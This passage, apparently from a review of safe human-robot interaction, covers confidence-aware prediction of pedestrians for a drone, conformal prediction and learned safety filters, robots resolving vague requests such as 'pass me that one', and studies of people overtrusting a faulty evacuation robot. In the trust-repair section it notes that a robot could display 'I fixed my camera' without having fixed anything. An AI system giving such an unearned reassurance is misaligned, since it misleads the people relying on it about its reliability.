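In their introduction, Fisac and colleagues wrote that their method guarantees flights that are collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), more carefully and accurately describes the paths as collision-free with high probability "to a good approximation".

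The last row of the table shows the largest difference from the Munich arm, which always has a checked way to stop. The drone has no equivalent, because even if it hovers, the modelled person does not react to it and might walk into it.

An observer can tell when someone exceeds the shield's assumed top speed and its guarantee no longer holds, but a single collision does not refute a probabilistic claim that the collision risk is 1%. About 300 trials without a collision would be needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%. A 1% risk for each path would be far too high for a factory robot, such as an arm holding a screwdriver, but it is easier to accept for a drone that weighs a few dozen grams.

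### Sixteen walkers and a simulated drone

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three setups. In the first, people walked straight to a goal that the software had been given. In the second, they walked to the same goal but had to go round a coffee spill that the software had no information about. In the third, they walked in a triangle, to two goals the software had been given and then back to the start, which it had not been given as a goal. The researchers replayed each walk while a simulated drone flew to a destination. They compared the adaptive method with two versions of the same planner with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and measured the drone's closest approach to the person and its flight time.

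On the straight walks, all three versions did about equally well. When people went round the spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the two fixed versions, which both came closer to people. On the triangular walks, all three came about equally close to people, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster than the other two.

These results support the idea that a robot should monitor the accuracy of its forecasts, but they are weaker evidence that it needs to do so in this way. The values 0.05 and 10 are opposite extremes, and the researchers did not test a moderate fixed value such as 1. They also did not test a simple forecast that people keep their present speed and direction, which was hard to beat in the crowd study by Poddar and colleagues. The recorded people could not react to the simulated drone, so the runs matched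 the assumption that people ignore it but did not test that assumption. Even if none of the 48 runs had ended in a collision, the true collision rate could still have been as high as 6%.

The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadcopter, around a person walking in the laboratory. The demonstration showed that the software can update its confidence and replan fast enough on real equipment, but it did not include a count of flights or a comparison.

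### Unlisted goals, several people and too much caution

The confidence estimate shows when a forecast has failed but doesn't supply a better one. Someone who walks steadily towards a door that isn't on the list of goals is predictable, but the software registers only her poor progress towards the listed goals. It therefore lowers β and spreads the forecast around those goals. The drone is right to become more careful when her destination is unknown, but it doesn't work out where she is going, however long she walks. The remedy is a better set of goals, and Fisac and colleagues suggest using a drop in confidence as the signal to revise the model.

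The estimate can also fall too late, because the software reacts to a surprising step only after seeing it. If a person half a metre away turns towards the drone, she reaches it in half a second, during which the drone can move about 12 centimetres in any one direction.

The calculation is much harder with several people, because a joint forecast for two people needs an entry for every combination of their positions. A grid of 2,500 cells becomes one of 6.25 million. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, avoided this by forecasting each person separately. They simulated 8,192 possible walks per person in parallel on a graphics processor, which took about 8 milliseconds for one person. With five people and 21 possible goals, their software still produced about 11 forecasts a second.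 They tested it on a wheeled robot that drove at up to 1.1 metres a second in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres.

With several people in the room, the forecasts again covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious to do its job. Lu and colleagues responded by assuming that anyone the camera saw standing still would not move fast. This frees a good deal of space, but it reintroduces the kind of confident assumption the method was designed to avoid, and people who are standing still sometimes start moving quickly.

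Their robot also gave up most of the original guarantee and did not use a proved tracking-error bound. The planner penalised a path only when the collision probability reached 10%, and when it found no collision-free path in time, the robot kept following the previous one. Where two forecasts overlapped, the software kept the higher probability instead of combining them. If two people each had an 8% chance of being in a spot, it recorded 8%, although the chance that at least one of them was there would be about 15% if they moved independently. Lu and colleagues saw near-misses, which they blamed on tracking errors and on people not moving as the model assumed, and they suggested adding a tracking bound. They also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, which neither their forecasts nor Fisac's accounted for.

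A wide spread can also cause the opposite error. A fixed threshold of 1% works only while the forecast is concentrated enough for some places to exceed it. Suppose the software is given only that the person walks at 1 metre a second in an open hall, and treats every place she could reach as equally likely. After 2.4 seconds that area is so large that a 42-centimetre square contains less than 1% of the probability wherever the planner puts it, so every path passes the check from then on. Replanning limits the damage, since the forecast for the next second is always tighter. The weakened check may partly explain why the drone with β fixed at 0.05, which ought to have been the most careful, came closer to people at the coffee spill than the adaptive one did.

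### Forecasts and filters learned from data

Fisac's human model is a short formula, but most newer forecasters are neural networks trained on recordings. The confidence check can be added to these too. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a network that predicts how people and vehicles will move. In one test scene, a car enters a junction early while the cars around it wait, and the network, influenced by the waiting cars, predicts that it will wait too. The robot car is approaching at 21 metres a second with the right of way. With the confidence check, the robot car detects the danger 47.8 metres before the line, a little over two seconds away. Without the check, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

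As of 2026, conformal prediction is the more common way to attach a guarantee to a learned forecast, and the Munich researchers used it for their camera-based shield. Suppose a network's errors on 99 fresh recordings are sorted from smallest to largest and the safety margin is set at the 95th. If the next error is drawn from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time. This holds whatever the network has learned and doesn't require assuming that people walk towards goals. But the 95% is an average over people like those in the recordings, so the robot can't use it to detect that a particular person is behaving oddly, as it can with β.

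The condition that the next error comes from the same source is hard to meet around people. *CoCoNav* (2026), a planner for crowds, recalibrates during the drive because pedestrians' behaviour changes with the surrounding scene, and the forecast errors change with it. A robot can also cause the change itself. When its software widens the margin, the robot moves differently and the people or machines around it respond, so the errors it measured earlier may no longer apply. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds an allowance for this loop. *When Environments Shift* (2026) keeps a formal guarantee as long as the change stays below a limit that the designer sets, but a designer has no obvious way of knowing how differently people in the next building will walk.

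The source of the calibration data also matters. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) derives its margins from simulated encounters between a robot and a learned model of a person, trained on pedestrians without robots, so any guarantee applies to the simulated people. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses elliptical regions because prediction errors are larger in some directions than others. When crowds differed from those in training, these regions contained the true position 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points more often than adaptive circles while covering 60% less area. These figures are averages from tests, not guarantees.

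Other researchers learn the shield itself, which they call a safety filter. Exact reachability calculations become unmanageable for machines with many joints, so a neural network approximates them, and the proof no longer covers the approximation. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) recovers part of the guarantee by testing the learned filter with conformal prediction. This guarantees that an interaction starting in a state the filter treats as safe will stay safe with high probability for a fixed length of time. The Munich shield's guarantee has no time limit, but it protects against much simpler behaviour.

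*FAITH* (2026) departs furthest from the original proof. Its filter learns without a model of the robot's physics and controls a 29-joint humanoid near a region representing a person. The robot steadies itself after a light push, but after a hard one it gives up its balance and falls away from the person. In a walking test, the filter reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the robot's performance without it. That rate is a measurement, whereas Herbert's box for the drone holds for every path and every disturbance within its stated limits. Nobody has computed such a box for a 29-joint machine as it falls.

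## A robot given an unclear instruction

Fisac's drone had to forecast where a person would walk, but a robot that takes orders also has to work out what a person means. Suppose Maria is sitting at a table with a white, a grey and a blue mug in a row. She points roughly towards them and tells the robot, "Pass me that one." A safety shield doesn't help, because the arm can hand over the wrong mug as safely as the right one. The robot can infer which mug she means from her words and behaviour, or it can ask her.

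### Inferring what the person means

The words "that one" could equally mean any of the three mugs. People understand such phrases because speaker and listener can see the same table, remember the same conversation and know that they share both. Kwok and colleagues want robots to build this common ground, and several of their own systems try to build part of it from speech, pointing or gaze. One study they cite for the idea, from 1983, was about how listeners understand words such as "this" and "that".

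M2GESTIC (2020) parses a spoken instruction with a neural network and then searches a knowledge graph, taking into account where the person is pointing. It weights the gesture by distance, which makes sense because a small error in the arm's angle matters more for a faraway object. On a table-top task, it came close to human accuracy when the instruction was unambiguous. When the instruction was ambiguous, adding pointing improved accuracy by 30%.

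Kwok and colleagues also cite their own finding that gaze is a strong cue to which object a person means and what they will do next. Pointing seems to be a better cue than gaze. *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) compared the two in recordings of people working together in virtual reality, and pointing predicted the intended object significantly more accurately. This makes sense because people look at many things they don't mean. In *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026), adding gestures that depict an object improved a speech-only model in the passages where that model was least certain.

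Mane, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Ges3ViG*, tested pointing in whole rooms. They took three-dimensional scans of 707 real rooms and inserted a computer-generated person pointing at the target object, with a random error of up to 9 degrees. Google's Gemini model wrote a short description of each target, because people use fewer words when they point. The Ges3ViG network locates the person and the joints of the arm, combines these with the words and compares the result with the objects in the scan. It then raises the scores of objects in line with the arm. An answer counts as correct if the volume shared by the network's box around an object and the true box is at least half of their combined volume. The test set has 9,391 examples.

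| What the software used | Correct, all examples | Correct, with similar objects nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Words only, best earlier model | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Words only, Ges3ViG without gestures | 39.5% | 37.3% |
| Only the bonus for objects in line with the arm | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Pointing, with every description replaced by "This object" | 38.2% | 36.8% |
| Words and pointing, full Ges3ViG | 58.7% | 55.8% |

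Pointing therefore gives a gain of about nine percentage points over the best model that uses words alone. Ges3ViG without gestures is a weak baseline, and comparing against it makes the gain look twice as large. Maria's request is closest to the fourth row, where the network found the right object in just over a third of cases. The bonus for objects in line with the arm added only 0.7 points to the full system, probably because it is the cosine of the angle between arm and object, which is 1 for an object exactly in line and still 0.98 for one 11 degrees off.

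No real person pointed in this test. Accuracy also fell with distance for every model that used gestures. *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (2023) tested a robot arm with real users, who directed it in two table-top tasks with several similar objects. The arm followed their instructions more successfully when they could point as well as speak.

A robot that takes several seconds to understand "that one" is also hard to work with. *COSM2IC* (Weerakoon, Subbaraju and colleagues, 2022) uses a small program to estimate how difficult each instruction is and choose a lighter or heavier network accordingly. On a table-top task with speech, vision and pointing, this cut the delay to a third of a heavier model's but lowered accuracy by about 5%. The paper compares it with other models that use the same cues, so the result doesn't show how much pointing adds to speech.

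### Recording the interpretation so that the person can correct it

Ges3ViG outputs a box around one object, so Maria would discover the robot's interpretation only when the arm moved. Kwok and colleagues want the robot to commit to an interpretation in its explicit world model, where she can inspect it. A system from Brown University has much of what this would need. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, describe a robot that searches for an object a person has asked for. It keeps a probability for each place where the object might be, which they call its belief, and updates the belief with every cue:

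new belief ∝ old belief × P(vision)<sup>w<sub>v</sub></sup> × P(gesture)<sup>w<sub>g</sub></sup> × P(words)<sup>w<sub>l</sub></sup>

Each P is the probability of the cue if the object were in that place, and each w sets how much the cue counts. The sign ∝ means that the software then scales the results to add up to one. For a pointing gesture,

P(gesture) = exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the pointing direction and the object, and σ sets how quickly the probability falls as that angle grows.

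Suppose the mugs are about 20 centimetres apart and a metre from Maria's hand, so neighbouring mugs are 11 degrees apart as seen from her wrist. Her arm points between the grey and blue mugs. Every weight is 1, σ is 15 degrees, and the three mugs start out equally likely. The last column shows the result if she adds "the blue one", assuming she is nine times as likely to say this if she wants the blue mug as if she wants another.

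| Mug | Angle from pointing direction | Belief after pointing | Belief after "the blue one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15° | 25% | 6% |
| Grey | 4° | 39% | 10% |
| Blue | 7° | 36% | 84% |

Pointing alone hardly separates the grey mug from the blue one, and this example is not unusually hard. When He and colleagues tested ways of estimating pointing direction on a public dataset of 4,221 examples, the best method was off by 14.4 degrees on average. At a distance of one metre, that is about 26 centimetres, more than the gap between the mugs.

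After Maria points, an explicit world model would record the robot's beliefs in a form she could understand: *wanted object: grey mug, 39%, because of pointing; alternatives: blue 36%, white 25%*. The robot could say "the grey one?" before it reaches, or begin its movement in a way that shows early where the hand is going, as in the work on legible motion that Kwok and colleagues cite. If Maria replies "no, the blue one", the software removes the grey mug and the belief in the blue one rises to 93%. The software can also keep the correction for the next time she says "that one". A single network that turns images into movements has no separate entry for her to correct.

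He and colleagues showed the belief on a screen while a four-legged robot with an arm searched for objects, but they did not test whether people could use the display to correct it. They also measured how much the robot's uncertainty fell after ten observations of five objects, three of which were identical red cups. It fell by 61% with words and gesture together, 41% with gesture alone and 34% with words alone. These figures measure how concentrated the belief became, not its accuracy, so the robot could have become more certain about the wrong cup.

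In simulations, the robot found the right object in 89% of trials when given both words and gestures, 71% with words only, 62% with gestures only and 48% with no instruction. The rate fell to 17% with a wrong gesture, 9% with wrong words and 2.4% with conflicting cues, so a misleading cue was much worse than none. A person whose partner pointed at one mug and described another would notice the conflict and ask, but this robot could only move, look or declare that it had found the object.

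### Asking when more than one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, meaning "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.

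These scores are unreliable by themselves, because language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, which some of the planners and shields described earlier use to size their safety margins. The designer first collects example requests for which the right answer is known. For each one, the software calculates how badly the model did:

κ = 1 − (score the model gave to the right option)

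It sorts these values from smallest to largest and picks out the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where N is the number of examples, ε is the error rate the designer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 examples and a 10% error rate, the position is 20 × 0.9, or 18. Suppose the three largest values are 0.66, 0.82 and 0.93. The 18th smallest is 0.82, so from now on the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − 0.82, or 0.18.

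As with the forecasting errors in the previous section, a new request of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 18 of those places its κ is at most 0.82, so the robot keeps the right option in at least 90% of cases. The number of examples limits the error rate a designer can promise. For a 1% error rate, the formula requires the 20th of 19 values, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time.

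Now Maria says "pass me that one", and the model gives the grey mug 0.48, the blue mug 0.39 and the white mug 0.13. The white mug falls below the 0.18 threshold, which leaves two options, so the robot asks, "The grey one or the blue one?" If she had said "pass me the blue one", the blue mug might have scored 0.93 and the others 0.04 and 0.03. Only the blue mug would have remained, and the robot would have handed it over without asking.

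The rule can still fail in two ways. If Maria wanted the white mug, the robot may ask her a question that leaves it out, and she can then stop the robot. If only one wrong option remains, the robot hands her the wrong mug without asking. The 10% includes both failures, although only the second would surprise her.

### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots, using PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023. One robot, an arm, sorted three toy food items according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The instructions revealed only some of these preferences. Because each trial had several steps, the researchers calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the step where the model was least confident in the right option. The other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, picked up objects and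 put them in a drawer or threw them away. It was given requests such as one to dispose of "it" when "it" could mean either an apple or a bottle of water.

"Robots That Ask for Help" compares KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler rule that adds options, from most to least confident, until their scores add up to a set total. The paper tunes the simpler rule in simulation to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo.

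| Experiment and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Toy food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, every trial |
| Toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |

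Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the first experiment, and KnowNo met its targets for correct plans in both experiments. It still asked in almost every trial of the toy-food task, even though the target allowed one trial in four to go wrong. Most of the benefit came from asking at all, but calibration reduced the share of steps at which the robot asked by 14 percentage points compared with the simpler rule, and it let the designer set a target in advance.

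In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes the robot can do whatever it decides to do.

A weaker language model asks for help more often, while a stronger one would presumably ask less because it would rule out more options. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E, the rate of asking in the kitchen tasks rose from 67% to 86%, but the plans were still correct 87% of the time. This is useful because a weaker model makes the robot more tiresome but doesn't raise its error rate above the promised limit.

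### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% in Maria's example is an average over many requests, and the rate for unclear requests may be much lower. Suppose eight requests in ten are clear, and the right option survives in 99% of them. The overall rate is still 90% if the right option survives in only 54% of the unclear requests, which the designer added the method to handle.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible sets of examples. With only 19 examples, the true rate would be below 70% for about one set in a hundred. Ren and colleagues used 400 and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99 sets in 100. Labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.

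The new requests must also resemble the examples. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples at home from the person it will serve, which would help. But people who work together gradually develop shorthand, so Maria's later requests may be vaguer than the examples.

Such a guarantee would be of little use if the right answer were often missing from the options. Option E formally handles this case, because "not listed here" is then the right answer, and the person can supply the missing step. But the language model has only a text description of the scene. If the camera misses a fourth mug behind the kettle, nothing in the description shows that the list of options is incomplete. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a complete description.

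They also assume that people always answer correctly. If a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and then chooses the metal one, KnowNo counts the outcome as a success. Keeping the metal bowl out of the microwave would take a separate check on the plan, such as the rule checker described in a later section.

None of the gesture systems above offers even this average guarantee, but conformal prediction can use scores that don't come from a language model. A designer could record requests, note which object each person wanted and use these records to calibrate the beliefs that He and colleagues compute. If the threshold were again 0.18, the robot would keep all three mugs as candidates after Maria's vague gesture and only the blue one after "the blue one". Her gesture would then reduce the number of questions, and the threshold would limit how often the robot relied on a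 wrong guess.

### Questions that do not help

*Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) presents MIEL, a system that combines inferring which object a person means with asking them. It runs on a Toyota household robot that has already mapped the objects in a room. MIEL estimates the target from the person's words, the direction of their arm and their choice of Japanese demonstrative. Japanese distinguishes things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both, so the demonstrative gives the robot a clue to the object's location that the English "that" does not. MIEL then passes the five most likely objects to the language model GPT-4o, which either picks one or asks a single question.

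The room contained 114 mapped objects. The researchers gave 30 instructions in each of three versions, for example "Bring me that stuffed pig", "Bring me that doll" and "Bring me that". For comparison, a person stood where the robot had stood and guessed the object, first without asking anything and then after asking a question.

| Instruction | Robot, no question | Robot, one question | Person, no question | Person, may ask |
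|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

Asking a question nearly tripled the robot's success on the vaguest instruction. People who asked nothing still did much better, so the robot's inference has a lot of room to improve. Oyama and colleagues suspect that the people also used the speaker's gaze, but the people were still wrong a third of the time. Thirty instructions are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that better inference alone won't make "bring me that" reliable, because the speaker doesn't always give enough information.

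The robot's questions were often poor. GPT-4o kept asking "What is the object used for?", which does little to distinguish two similar mugs. Before any question, the right object was among the robot's top five for only 47% of the vaguest instructions, so for more than half of them GPT-4o was choosing from a list without the right object. Option E in KnowNo is meant to catch this failure. MIEL also had trouble with objects that someone had moved since it mapped the room. Its map is a simple explicit world model, useful as common ground only while it matches what the person can see.

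Oyama and colleagues allowed only one question because more would take time and burden the user. They would prefer the robot to succeed without asking. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) argue in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that researchers usually choose the question that best divides the candidates, whether or not a person can easily answer it. Hard questions lead to uncertain or wrong answers, and then to more questions. The paper's system weighs how well a question separates the objects against how easily people can answer it. Wrong answers are also a problem for KnowNo, whose guarantee assumes that every answer is correct.

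### Robot models that act without asking

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) calls this approach "Listen-and-Act" and notes that it typically fails when someone says "Give me the mug" and there are several mugs. It adds a dialogue stage in which the robot asks questions until the instruction is unambiguous, and only then starts to move.

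Some of these networks barely use the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested several of them with an empty instruction. On tasks where the scene strongly suggested the goal, OFT still succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 100% with the proper instruction, while π<sub>0.5</sub> fell from 91% to 32% and SmolVLA from 89% to zero. Where the scene allowed several goals, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded only 6% of the time without an instruction. The models differ greatly, but all of them relied on the instruction mainly when the scene did not settle the goal. A network that has learned to do without the instruction in familiar scenes is unlikely to detect that it is ambiguous.

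*The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) also reports that the instructions in training data are much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech. Its method therefore gives the robot explicit commands built from the sentence patterns in the robot's training data. That could help with Maria's request only after something has established that she means the blue mug.

Benchmarks have begun to reward robots for asking when an instruction is unclear. In a test from *ProGAL-VLA* (2026), a scene might contain two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple. The robot should pick up the blue block when told to, but if told only to "pick up the block", it should signal that it needs clarification, and it fails if it simply picks one. Other vague requests don't need clarification. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*,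 report that their robot planned correctly more than 80% of the time for requests such as "I'm thirsty". A reasonable guess is often good enough for such a request because several objects may satisfy a thirsty person, whereas a request for the mug Maria pointed at can be met by only one object.

Recognising that a request is unclear remains difficult when the words sound complete. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) tested current models on Japanese conversations between people and robots. The models reliably noticed ambiguity in the wording, for example when the speaker left out the object. They failed when the ambiguity lay in the scene, for example when the speaker said "take that mug" and there were three mugs on the table. Earlier dialogue helped a great deal with missing words but little with ambiguity in the scene. KnowNo's calibration would still work with a model like this, but if the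 model often gave the right mug a low score, the threshold would drop and the robot would ask about almost everything.

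## People who followed a faulty robot in a staged fire emergency

If a robot hands Maria the wrong mug, she can correct it because she knows which mug she wants. Interaction-centred designs depend on such corrections. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested what people do when they know less than the robot seems to. In the main experiment, all 26 people followed a robot guiding them out of a building that appeared to be on fire, though half of them had just watched it get lost.

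Researchers call trust in a robot calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Overtrust is relying on a robot more than its abilities justify. Distrusting a reliable robot leads people to override it when they shouldn't.

### Smoke in the corridor

The study took place in a building at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to the university's press account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers recruited 42 volunteers in total, most of them college students, and did not tell them the study's real purpose. A wheeled robot with a lit sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms holding illuminated wands led each volunteer to a meeting room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. In the main experiment, it took an efficient route with 13 people and a roundabout one with the other 13. Some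 volunteers saw it enter the wrong room and circle twice before reaching the right one.

While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, whose arms now pointed towards a back exit. The volunteer had never used this exit, and it had no exit sign, unlike the front door they had come in through.

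After all 26 people had followed the robot, the researchers made it behave worse for another 16. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, lists three conditions: a broken robot (five people, by subtraction), an immobilised robot (five people) and incorrect guidance (six people). For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency.

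Robinette said in a 2016 KUER radio interview, *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, that 37 of 42 participants followed the robot. Subtracting the first 26 gives the last row of the table.

| What the robot did | Participants | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Went efficiently to the meeting room | 13 | 13 |
| Took a roundabout route to the meeting room | 13 | 13 |
| Broke down, stood still or pointed to the dark room | 16 | 11 |

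Of the other five, three went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on, and two stayed beside the robot without going to either exit. Robinette and colleagues report that most people whom the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, so at most two of those six took the exit they knew to be safe. According to Georgia Tech, some people followed the robot's directions to the room even though furniture blocked it.

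Afterwards, participants rated the emergency low for realism, though their confusion scores changed noticeably. Few had noticed the exit sign. Participants had concentrated on the robot and told the researchers that they trusted it.

### When following is a mistake

The 13 people who had seen the robot get lost were not obviously wrong to follow it. In the main experiment it pointed to a real exit, and smoke filled the corridor they would have used to go back. Whether to follow a robot that has failed once depends on how strongly that failure predicts another and how good the alternative is.

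Suppose a visitor starts out 95% sure that the robot is reliable. A reliable robot loses its way on 5% of trips, and a faulty one on 80%. After watching it get lost, she should lower her estimate to

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

If a reliable robot finds a safe exit 99% of the time and a faulty one 40%, following it now gives her a 72% chance of reaching safety, compared with 96% before the failure. She should take the marked front door if she thinks it offers a 90% chance. If the smoke has reduced that to 60%, the robot is still the better choice. (Nobody measured any of these figures for the Georgia Tech robot.)

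The dark room is much stronger evidence of overtrust, because under any plausible estimates a blocked room with no visible exit is a worse choice than a door the person used a few minutes earlier. But only six people faced that choice. Even if two of them did take the front door, the true proportion who would do so could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

The main experiment also could not measure how much the robot's earlier mistakes mattered, because everyone followed it in both groups. Even when all 13 people in a group follow the robot, the true rate of refusal could be as high as 21%, so seeing the robot get lost may have put off one person in ten without the researchers detecting it. The result rules out, for volunteers like these, the large drop in trust that the researchers had expected.

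For a designer, the person in these experiments is a kind of runtime monitor, meant to detect the robot's errors and step in. She has to notice the error, conclude that the robot is unreliable and act against its directions. Participants often failed at the first step, since few saw the exit sign. They may have failed at the other two as well, since *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological analysis, describes them as following the robot even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way.

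Maria can take all three steps because she knows the right answer herself. Someone in a smoky corridor doesn't know which exits are open and may reasonably suppose that an emergency robot does. Wagner told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe such machines "know more about the world than they really do". Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask the related question of how far a robot that shares control with a person can trust that person. They want designers to assess whether the person can do the task and what state they are in, such as how tired they are. By that test, an evacuee who has never seen the building's floor plan is poorly placed to catch a robot's navigation errors.

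### Did they think it was real?

The low realism scores support the objection that the study may have measured obedience to the experimenters more than trust in the robot. Participants who guessed that the fire was staged had nothing to lose by following the robot, and may have treated its directions as instructions from the experimenters.

In earlier studies with simulated buildings on a screen, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people more likely to overtrust a robot, perhaps because they hand over responsibility when their safety is at stake. But if the participants did not find the emergency realistic, fear is unlikely to fully explain why they followed the robot. Confusion or the physical presence of a large machine with lights and moving arms may be a better explanation.

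In simulations, people do consider both a robot's mistakes and what other people do. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual study that compared two ways of guiding people. In shepherding, one robot leads the person all the way to the exit. With handoffs, robots wait at junctions, and each points the person towards the next. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

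| What participants saw | Followed, shepherding | Followed, handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Robot had made a mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

With shepherding, the mistake alone reduced following by a fifth and the crowd alone by two fifths. If the two effects had been independent, 36% would still have followed after seeing both, so people who already doubt the robot seem to give much more weight to what others do. The Georgia Tech volunteers had no crowd to watch. Wagner reports "mixed results" from the laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulation results with physical robots.

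*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger physical study, in which a smoke alarm went off while 112 people who were not expecting it were in the building. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% followed. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), by the same group, describes the procedure for one condition with 14 people. Both exits had signs, an operator again drove the robot remotely, and all but two people followed it. The missing sign at Georgia Tech therefore can't fully explain why people follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit. But the robot in this condition had led people to their task without a mistake, so following it was sensible, and the result does not show whether they would still have followed it after an earlier failure.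 Wagner worked on both papers as well as the Georgia Tech study, so they are not independent replications.

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) avoided the problem of a staged emergency by having a robot ask people to let it into a university dormitory with controlled access. According to Wagner's slides, the students had recently received security warnings and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot posed as a food-delivery machine, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Ten of the 14 groups it approached also let it in.

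In 15 of these encounters, people recognised that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those they let it in anyway, with no smoke or alarm to hurry them. They may not have taken the thought very seriously, and politeness could explain some of the behaviour. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* raises a similar possibility about a game in which players picked bricks of different values. In about 30% of cases, players passed over a visible brick of the highest value for a hidden one that the robot indicated. The paper attributes this to overtrust but allows that the players may have been trying to be kind to the robot.

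### Apologies and authority

As a remedy, Robinette said in the NPR interview carried by KUER that a robot should tell people when it has made a mistake and whether they should trust it in future. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a warning is enough, because some volunteers followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it had broken down.

A robot's messages can also raise people's trust without improving the robot. In simulated evacuations by Wagner and colleagues, a robot took a roundabout route and then displayed a message, such as an apology, a promise to do better or "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera". These messages restored trust when they appeared as the person had to choose an exit, but worked much less well right after the mistake. In one comparison on Wagner's slides, 23% of participants trusted the robot after an early message and 70%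 after a late one. Researchers call this trust repair, though a robot could display the camera message without having fixed anything.

In a 2021 review, Wagner also advises designers to make evacuation robots authoritative, with emergency lights and forceful gestures, because people often ignore alarms. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot that hesitates or lists its doubts may fail to get anyone out. But authority also makes people obey a faulty robot, and Georgia Tech's researchers suspected that theirs had become an "authority figure". Wagner's answer is to put "do no harm" first and to keep evacuation robots out of buildings until their developers have shown that the robots meet this requirement. This returns responsibility for catching errors from evacuees to engineers, who are better able to catch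 them.

### Proving that a robot deserves trust

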